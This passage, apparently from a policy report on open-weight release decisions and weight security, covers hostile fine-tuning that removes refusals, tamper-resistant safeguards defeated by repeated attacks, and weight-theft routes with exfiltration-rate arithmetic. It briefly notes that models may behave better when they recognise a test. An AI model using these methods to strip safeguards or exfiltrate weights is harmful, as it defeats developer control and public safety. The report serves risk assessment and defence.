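| Cost of waiting | 2 | Above about 5 |
| Dangerous models the test misses | None | Above about 60% |
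| Safe models the test wrongly blocks | None | Above about 38% |
| Share of the harm rivals would cause anyway | None | Above about 60% |

The first row is a reason for caution about the example. The developer should wait if the chance that a new model is dangerous is one in 200 and publish if it is one in 1,000, but few people could say with confidence which figure is right.

Small errors can also combine to reverse the decision. If the chance of danger is 0.3%, waiting loses 3 units and the test misses 20% of dangerous models, publishing now is worth 6.97 and waiting about 6.38. None of these three changes would have reversed the decision alone.

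Commey had the same difficulty with a much more detailed model. It compares four policies for an AI model: keeping control of it, giving it to defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Each is best for some plausible inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best 43.6% of the time and keeping control 18.3%. Keeping control was best 32.3% of the time when Commey let the inputs vary more widely, and 7.7% when they varied less. These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose and aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Nobody has measured some of the inputs, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how many new attackers a public release creates, and how often closed models block legitimate defensive work.

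Some losses are also hard to measure on a single scale. In the example, comparing deaths with better software requires putting a price on a death. Sunstein argues that people often call a loss irreversible because it differs in kind from money, as the loss of a species does, and not only because it is large. A developer that uses an expected-value calculation should also list possible deaths separately, so that decision-makers can see what the total includes.

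### Harm with no credible upper bound

The example caps the harm at 1,000 units, or $100 billion. Nobody could defend such a limit for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. If the harm were a million units, publishing now would be worth about −4,990 units. Even waiting for a test that misses one dangerous model in ten would be worth about −492 units, so the developer should never publish. If the figure for harm were large enough, no imperfect test could justify publishing, so whoever chose the figure would in effect have made the decision.

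Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, supports special precautions against catastrophic outcomes, partly because people underestimate how much an enormous loss should count, even when it is unlikely. But removing the worst case can sometimes create more serious problems than it solves. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein goes further and argues that because every choice carries risks, a rule of avoiding all risks would forbid every choice, including doing nothing. For example, someone could describe an unlimited disaster that follows from publishing a model and another that follows from leaving it in the hands of one company.

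Before withholding a model because it might contribute to a disaster, a decision-maker can ask for a specific route from the model to the disaster, including who would use the model, what they lack now, and which missing step it would supply. A developer can test a claim that specific. If nobody can describe a plausible route, the unlimited scale of an imagined harm is a poor reason to withhold a useful model.

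If there is a plausible route, the developer should stop relying on the expected value and keep the weights private until it has good evidence that the model can't supply the missing step. A low probability estimate isn't enough, because it may be badly wrong. Meanwhile, the developer can provide many of the benefits in ways it can still reverse, by hosting the model and giving vetted researchers and defenders more access than ordinary customers.

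The developer should examine just as closely how withholding the weights could lead to disaster. Wrongly withholding them is easier to correct than wrongly releasing them, but only if someone checks whether the decision was a mistake. Commey recommends that a developer record in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a comparable foreign model or a large fall in the cost of running one. A comparable model that is already public should count heavily in favor of release, because withholding can no longer keep that capability from attackers. A rival's expected release should count for less, since the rival may be waiting to see what this developer does.

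## Checks before an open-weight release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it has to find out what other people could turn the model into, because it can't change their copies afterwards. The process for approving a release has six steps. The developer chooses the training data, tests the finished model, tests it again after deliberately making it more dangerous, compares it with models already available, decides how to release it, and records who may stop the release.

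### Why the danger threshold is lower

A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer stops a release or adds protection. Suppose two companies have identical models that could give a beginner some useful help with a weapon. The company that hosts its model can still limit misuse after release, but the one that publishes its weights mostly can't, so it should stop at a lower level of capability.

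Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2026 framework, which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. They judge risk by where a model runs, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse even if the model's abilities stay the same. A hosting company can turn some customers away, but published weights are available to ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and rich organisations all at once. The developer therefore has to measure the most a well-resourced group could get out of the model.

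The threshold can also rise over time. If companies that make DNA to order begin to check every order, a model that was too dangerous to publish last year may be acceptable this year. The framework gives no numbers and relies on holistic judgment, so a developer could justify almost any decision after seeing the results. A developer can guard against this by writing down its own thresholds before testing.

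### Choosing the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a large collection of text. If the developer removes dangerous material from that text first, the model never learns it, and removing the model's refusals is not enough to get that knowledge from the model.

The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on all the data, and the others on data with most of the text on weapons-relevant biology removed. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it found harmless.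 The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

To avoid using real weapons instructions, the researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless facts. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general abilities.

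The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model, didn't restore the knowledge either.

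This is a large improvement on a low standard. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra expense. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons material would probably be harder to assemble, which would discourage an amateur more than a government.

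Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. In another test, the researchers gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped. But none of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

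O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could read it without a model. This is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a beginner who has fifty papers and needs someone to explain how they fit together. A stronger model would be better at explaining them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that partly filtering the training data achieves little. For gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same cuts. A model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it, so half a dataset could be enough. Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text don't reliably stay polite after someone retrains them.

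### Testing the finished model

The developer next tests the model in the form it would release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes the company's tests of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, a wide range of other misuse, and harmful requests made through text, images and audio in 17 languages. The last set paired each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one. Without such pairs, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

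Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme against its users or sabotage their work. None found that Inkling would add meaningfully to what people could already do with other open-weight models, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of other such models. The company's account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were.

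A test result means little unless the developer has specified which attackers it is worried about. An experienced virologist might learn nothing new from a model that would greatly help a student. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial so that they can't choose a flattering comparison later.

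It also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A bad result is therefore a good reason to stop, while a good result is worth only as much as the effort that went into getting a bad one. (It is worth even less if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.)

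### Testing after hostile modification

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains the model further before release to find out how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss show why this is necessary. On one OpenAI test, which contains long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but after more training it scored higher than the experts.

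In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and several million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on it. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero and did little harm to its other abilities. They then made one version as good as they could at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another as good as they could at hacking.

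The biology version improved on many tests but remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it scored below a strong expert's 54%. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

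The version trained for hacking hardly improved. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on professional-level puzzles it hadn't seen. They estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested failed every task unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands.

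Those hacking results are now badly out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. A developer can still use OpenAI's method, but it can't rely on OpenAI's results for reassurance about its own model.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model reached what it calls "High" capability. In biology, that means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level, and the company published the weights.

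An outside review makes this conclusion more credible but shows where it is weakest. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led OpenAI to run more checks on the test of laboratory procedures. An earlier version of that test had overestimated the models' performance. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only changes that would take no more than 14 business days, and didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

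METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. The thresholds matter because o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, had outscored the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of laboratory procedures, so the rating may have depended heavily on that test. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the threshold.

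OpenAI may also have missed some of what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that the model had only simple tools, and that they didn't try to restore the text filtered out in pretraining. METR adds a case that OpenAI left out of scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for good reasons and publishes the result for others to build on.

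In a narrower test, Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. Its account doesn't describe the second part of OpenAI's test, which trained the model to be better at biology or hacking. The result is good evidence about what happens if somebody removes the model's refusals, but weaker evidence about what a determined team of specialists could do with it.

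Testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed was unusual in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers did it rigorously. Outsiders can't easily do this testing later, because retraining a model takes a lot of computing power and, as Casper and colleagues point out, there are far too many public versions to test each one.

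### Whether a safeguard lasts

A developer might argue that it can release a model above its capability threshold because the model's safeguards are hard to remove. Two methods from 2024 show how easily such a claim can be wrong. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of them, TAR, which was meant to remove a model's weapons-related knowledge and keep others from teaching it back. In tests against 28 simulated attackers, TAR had reportedly withstood up to 5,000 steps of hostile training.

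Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The test offered four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the protected model started at about that level. For each attack, the best of the five attempts raised the model's score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's. Two of these attacks had failed completely in the original tests. The other method, which was meant to prevent harmful answers in general, also failed when they repeated the attacks.

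An attacker can try again, so the average attempt matters less than the best one. If a safeguard stops an attack 80% of the time, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of getting through at least once. Twenty attempts raise this to about 99%.

Qi and colleagues also found problems that had nothing to do with retraining. When they changed only the format of the questions, an early TAR model's score rose from about 25% to more than 45%, so it evidently still had much of the knowledge. A later version fixed this and would have looked successful on a test of weapons knowledge alone. But it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests.

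They suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers do with safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes.

Later researchers have made more progress on the tests than on the problem itself. *TamperTest* measures a model's safety throughout the hostile training, while older tests measured it only at the beginning and end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining isn't enough, because someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal signals without changing its weights, which takes far fewer resources.

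In modular training, a more ambitious approach, the developer tries to confine a dangerous capability to a separate part of the model during pretraining. It could then, in principle, publish the model without that part and host the complete version for vetted users. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale. Until it works on large models, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should disregard the model's refusals and rely on any other safeguard only against attacks it has already withstood.

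### Comparing the model with what people already have

To estimate marginal risk, the developer gives the same tests to models that people can already download. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss did before its extra training. In the tests with SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

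The comparison was uneven because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. This erred on the side of caution, since the other models would probably have done better with the same training, making gpt-oss look less exceptional. A developer that gave the extra training only to the other models could make its own dangerous model look ordinary. The fairest comparison gives every model the same tools, number of attempts and extra training, although this multiplies the cost.

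Small differences may also be noise. One of OpenAI's new tests compares models with human experts on 52 questions. For a score near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52), or about 14 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two models is often smaller if both answer the same questions, but a gap of one or two points on such a test is still weak evidence of a real difference.

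Test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use, so Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would put existing dangers within reach of more people. A model that runs on a laptop can add risk even if a much larger public model scores higher.

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simpler check. This saves effort, but as the best models improve, a model well below them can still be capable of helping someone make a weapon. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level. They also advise developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as its marginal risk.

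### Choosing how to release it

A developer can choose a level of openness between keeping the weights secret and giving them to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety and the risks of each case. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI takes a similar approach with three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
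|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have retrained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the sites that distribute the model take further measures | Restricts the release or widens it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line such as a serious biological threat | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

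The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. For a hosted model, the developer can manage a yellow risk by checking customers' identities, filtering answers and monitoring use, but it loses these controls when it publishes the weights. The developer therefore shouldn't release a yellow model's weights yet. The model can become green if the developer makes it safer, learns more about it, or waits for outside defences to improve.

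The framework also has a rule for a model that turns red after release. Because the developer can't reverse the release, the response must shift to the "ecosystem", which includes the sites that distribute the model and the companies that run it. The rule is realistic, but unlike a bank whose recovery trigger has tripped, the developer must rely mainly on others to act.

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually, with open weights as a possible last step. Thinking Machines describes a route that begins with hosted access for a small group, including defenders who can use the time to prepare, and then gives the public monitored access. The developer can also let customers train their own versions on its servers, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights. This lets customers do more harm than ordinary hosted access would, but the developer can monitor the training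 and cut off anyone who abuses it.

At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never reach the last stage. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify the next stage or what should stop a release. Without such conditions, a developer could move through the stages on schedule and publish the model regardless of what it learns.

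Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use its abilities for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI co-wrote, which cites the company's own release statement. The staged release shows that a company with a strong commercial interest in open weights can delay them. The account doesn't include the test results or what result would have led Z.AI to keep the weights private.

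For part of 2026, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private after years of publishing those of its Llama models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the release was justified because "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the same safeguards adequate for a related model, which Meta released only within Meta AI, its own assistant.

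These documents explain why Meta thought a hosted release was safe. They also imply a reason to withhold the weights, since the safeguards they describe would not hold once other people had a copy. But safety may not have been Meta's main motive. *Life After Llama* interprets the change as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, and either motive would have led to the same decision.

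Meta returned to open weights in August, when it published the model Muse Glimmer, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). It also announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. For that release, Meta would need evidence that the model is acceptable without the safeguards on Meta's servers, so it can't simply reuse the argument from its earlier reports.

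### Recording who may stop the release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is fairly clear about who decides. Meta usually tests a version of the model without safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate its danger. Either of them may later ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The framework also requires Meta to update its published safety report promptly when a change, such as a move from closed to open release, materially alters the risk. Meta also plans to let employees report violations anonymously.

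This arrangement is weak because the Chief AI Officer both oversees the evaluations and can approve the release. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by letting someone who isn't responsible for the launch stop it without anyone else's approval. The company should record who this person is, the thresholds chosen before testing, the reasons for any decision to go ahead despite a bad result, and which changes reopen the decision. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any important change to the model's training, its tools or the way the developer releases it.

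### One model through the gate

Suppose a developer worries that its model, Heron, could help a beginner produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer has a test of 400 questions about laboratory problems, on which experts score about 60%. Before testing, it decides to publish the weights if Heron's worst-case score is below 50%, consider a staged release from 50% up to 60%, and keep the weights private at 60% or above. It would host Heron up to a score of 70%, because it can filter a hosted model's answers and withdraw the model. With 400 questions the margin of error is about five points, so the developer adds five points to every score. The head of safety can stop the release without anyone else's agreement.

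The developer filters the training data and then tests Heron in four conditions:

| Version of Heron | Score | With the margin | Zone if testing ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer plans to release it | 3% | 8% | Green |
| With refusals removed | 36% | 41% | Green |
| After further training in biology | 42% | 47% | Green |
| After the same training, with relevant documents supplied | 52% | 57% | Yellow |

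The developer would have published Heron's weights if it had skipped the last test. It compares Heron with the best open-weight model available, which scores 44% after the same training and with the same documents. Heron scores about eight points higher, so publishing its weights would add to what attackers can already get. The head of safety therefore chooses a staged release.

The company hosts Heron for four months and lets vetted researchers train versions of it on the company's servers. If one group reaches 58% with a method the company hadn't tried, adding the margin brings the score to 63%, and the head of safety stops the open release. The company can keep hosting the model because the score is still below 70%.

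Two other results could allow Heron's release. The developer might train a new version with better filtering that scores 43% even with the documents, or 48% with the margin added, which is in the green zone. Or the researchers might find nothing worse than the original 52%, while another company publishes a model that scores 51% under the same conditions. The head of safety could then approve the release because keeping Heron private would protect very little, but should record that the two models together still leave the public with a yellow level of risk.

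The order of these events matters more than the exact thresholds. If the developer had published the weights before the researchers reached 58%, Heron would have turned red only after other people had copies on their computers, too late for the head of safety to stop the release.

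## Checks against theft of weights

A theft can put a model's weights out of the developer's control as completely as a release can, but the developer doesn't decide when it happens. Heron's head of safety could stop the open release after seeing a bad test result, but a theft has no approval step at which someone could stop it. The developer therefore has to attach this gate to a step it controls, and the best one is the start of training. Before training a model that could turn out to be dangerous, the developer should check that its security can already stop the people who might steal that model.

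A developer that waited for test results before protecting its weights would be too late. Partly trained weights exist before anyone can test the finished model, and strong protection takes a long time to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and special chips.

The protection also has to last for as long as the model is worth stealing. If the chance of theft is 3% a year, it is about 9% over three years.

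### Five levels of security

People in the field often describe protection against weight theft using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

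| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access logs and a second login check |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
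| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data, built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one route. For example, even perfect encryption of the main file doesn't protect a forgotten second copy.

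In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

### What Anthropic promises

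Anthropic's published policy refers directly to RAND's levels, so its commitments are fairly easy to compare with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, says the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records that it narrowed the standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

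Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models, including those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and those that could automate the work of top research teams. But it won't commit to SL4 unless other developers do the same. It argues that if careful companies stopped to improve their protection, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

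This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it has some merit. A thief who can choose between several similar models will probably go for the least protected one, so SL4 at one company achieves little if its closest rivals are at SL2. The argument doesn't apply to a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get the same abilities anywhere else.

Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to making safeguards a condition of going ahead. As Anthropic describes it, the policy required stricter safeguards, including some against theft, once a model crossed a certain level of capability. The current policy relies more on public goals, and the company will grade its own progress towards them. A developer can miss a goal and carry on training, which is a serious weakness when the failure can't be undone.

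Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends securing every application that uses the weights and detecting attempts to copy them, but it describes a research approach and doesn't commit the company to a particular level of security. Even a firm commitment wouldn't prove that a company had reached that level. Outsiders would need an independent test to confirm that it had, since a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences.

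### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. RAND's SL2 already requires a company to store weights only on servers, and either to block copies that break its rules or to search its network for them regularly. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, although the speaker expected this to stop.

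A company can also limit how many people have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Most researchers don't need direct access, because they can run and train a model through software that never gives them the file. In 2024 Anthropic planned to make access temporary and to require a stated reason and a colleague's approval. It also planned to place fake weights on its network that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

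The two best-known leaks support this approach. The LLaMA weights leaked after Meta had given them to approved researchers, and the Mistral weights leaked after Mistral had given them to a customer, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented either leak.

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read, so a hacker who takes over the server would find only the encrypted version. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to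 resist physical attacks on the chip. New chip features take years to develop, so an AI developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

### Limiting the data that can leave

Weights are much larger than most stolen secrets, so a developer can slow their theft by installing hardware that limits how fast data leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights, however clever the attack.

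Transfer time is the file's size divided by the speed. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes, and the company needs 24 hours to notice a theft and cut the connection.

| Maximum speed | Time to send the whole file | Share gone after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | All |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | All |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 86% |
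| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 9% |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | Under 0.1% |

At 1 gigabyte per second, the company would react more than 23 hours after the thief had finished, but at 1 megabyte per second it would react ten days before. Detection helps only while the company can still cut off the transfer, so a company that needs three days to react should keep the limit below about 3.9 megabytes per second. It should leave a wide margin, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief might be able to shrink the file considerably before transferring it, although the paper tested mainly small models.

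*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a limit of this kind, which lets the company make backups but gives it time to catch a thief. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit so low that a theft would fail even if nobody noticed it. The limit in the last row of the table comes close to that, since the model would probably be out of date before the transfer finished.

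Such a low limit works only if the model's legitimate output is small. Suppose 10 million people each receive 5,000 words a day from a hosted model. At about 6 bytes a word, the model sends out 300 gigabytes a day, or roughly 3.5 megabytes per second. A thief using all of that capacity could send out the terabyte in little more than three days. In practice the theft would take longer, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving. A service that produces video would need a far higher limit, which would remove most of the protection.

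RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view could be right for some models, since a limit suits a model that a few hundred researchers use inside the company much better than it suits a popular image generator.

Developers can tighten the limit on a public model's outgoing data in several ways. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is easier to compress than weights, so a developer can compress the answers and lower the limit by the amount saved. It also suggests that the most capable model could send only very short replies to a weaker model, which would write the full answers for customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data, recommends checking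 that every message leaving the server answers an incoming request.

None of this stops an employee from walking out with a hard drive. Thiergart and colleagues would even require encrypted drives for large transfers between sites, so their plan still depends on vetting staff and never leaving one person alone with the equipment.

### Two incidents in October 2026

Two security incidents at leading AI developers became public in October 2026. Neither company reported losing any weights.

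On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). Officials allege that the engineer wanted to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

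If the allegation is true, the case shows that an employee can get past defences designed for outsiders. It is poor evidence about the security of the weights, because a microphone can't record a terabyte of numbers, though it could record an idea for building a better model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some techniques, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't protect a secret that small.

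Later in the month, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reportedly used flaws in business software that Anthropic uses (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*) and found ways into its sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral denied.

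This is good evidence that automated attackers can get into the ordinary business software of a leading AI company. It doesn't show whether they could also have reached the weights. Salary records and internal messages might help a thief choose which employee to bribe, but the thief would still have to get through the separate protection around the weights.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) summarises a statement from Anthropic that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. A response within a day would have been fast enough to stop someone copying a terabyte of weights at 1 megabyte per second, but far too slow at 1 gigabyte per second.

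As of early December 2026, there still seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and victims often take years to discover such attacks.

### Stolen weights and stolen money

A bank has more options after a fraud than a developer has after its weights are stolen. Suppose a fraudster tricks a bank into sending $10 million of a customer's money abroad. If the bank notices quickly, it can ask the receiving bank to freeze the account, and might get $4 million back. It can replace the other $6 million from its own funds, and because one dollar is as good as another, the customer loses nothing.

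After a theft of its weights, an AI developer can fix the vulnerability the thief used, change its passwords, study its logs and warn the government. These steps may prevent a second theft, but they don't affect the copy the thief already has. The developer still has its weights, but it has lost sole control over them and has no way to replace that.

Unlike the loss from a fraudulent payment, the harm from stolen weights probably isn't proportional to the amount taken. A developer that cuts off a transfer after 90% of the file has gone may still prevent most of the harm, since an incomplete model is probably much less useful. If it acts just after the last piece leaves, it prevents none of the harm. Even after interrupting a theft, the developer has to guard against another attempt, because a thief who comes back needs only the missing part.

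### What strong security costs

Strong security slows research. Under the draft SL5 standard, staff would have to test and sign all code before running it on the systems that hold the weights, and could not bring wireless devices into the secure areas. The rules might also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only by moving drives between them. RAND expects SL4 to reduce convenience and efficiency much more than SL3. At SL5, engineers might have to leave a service broken because they couldn't connect an outside device to repair it.

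If these rules slowed a company's research by 10%, it would fall about five weeks behind in a year. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind a rival that might be less careful. The 10% is only an illustration, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the rules would slow research.

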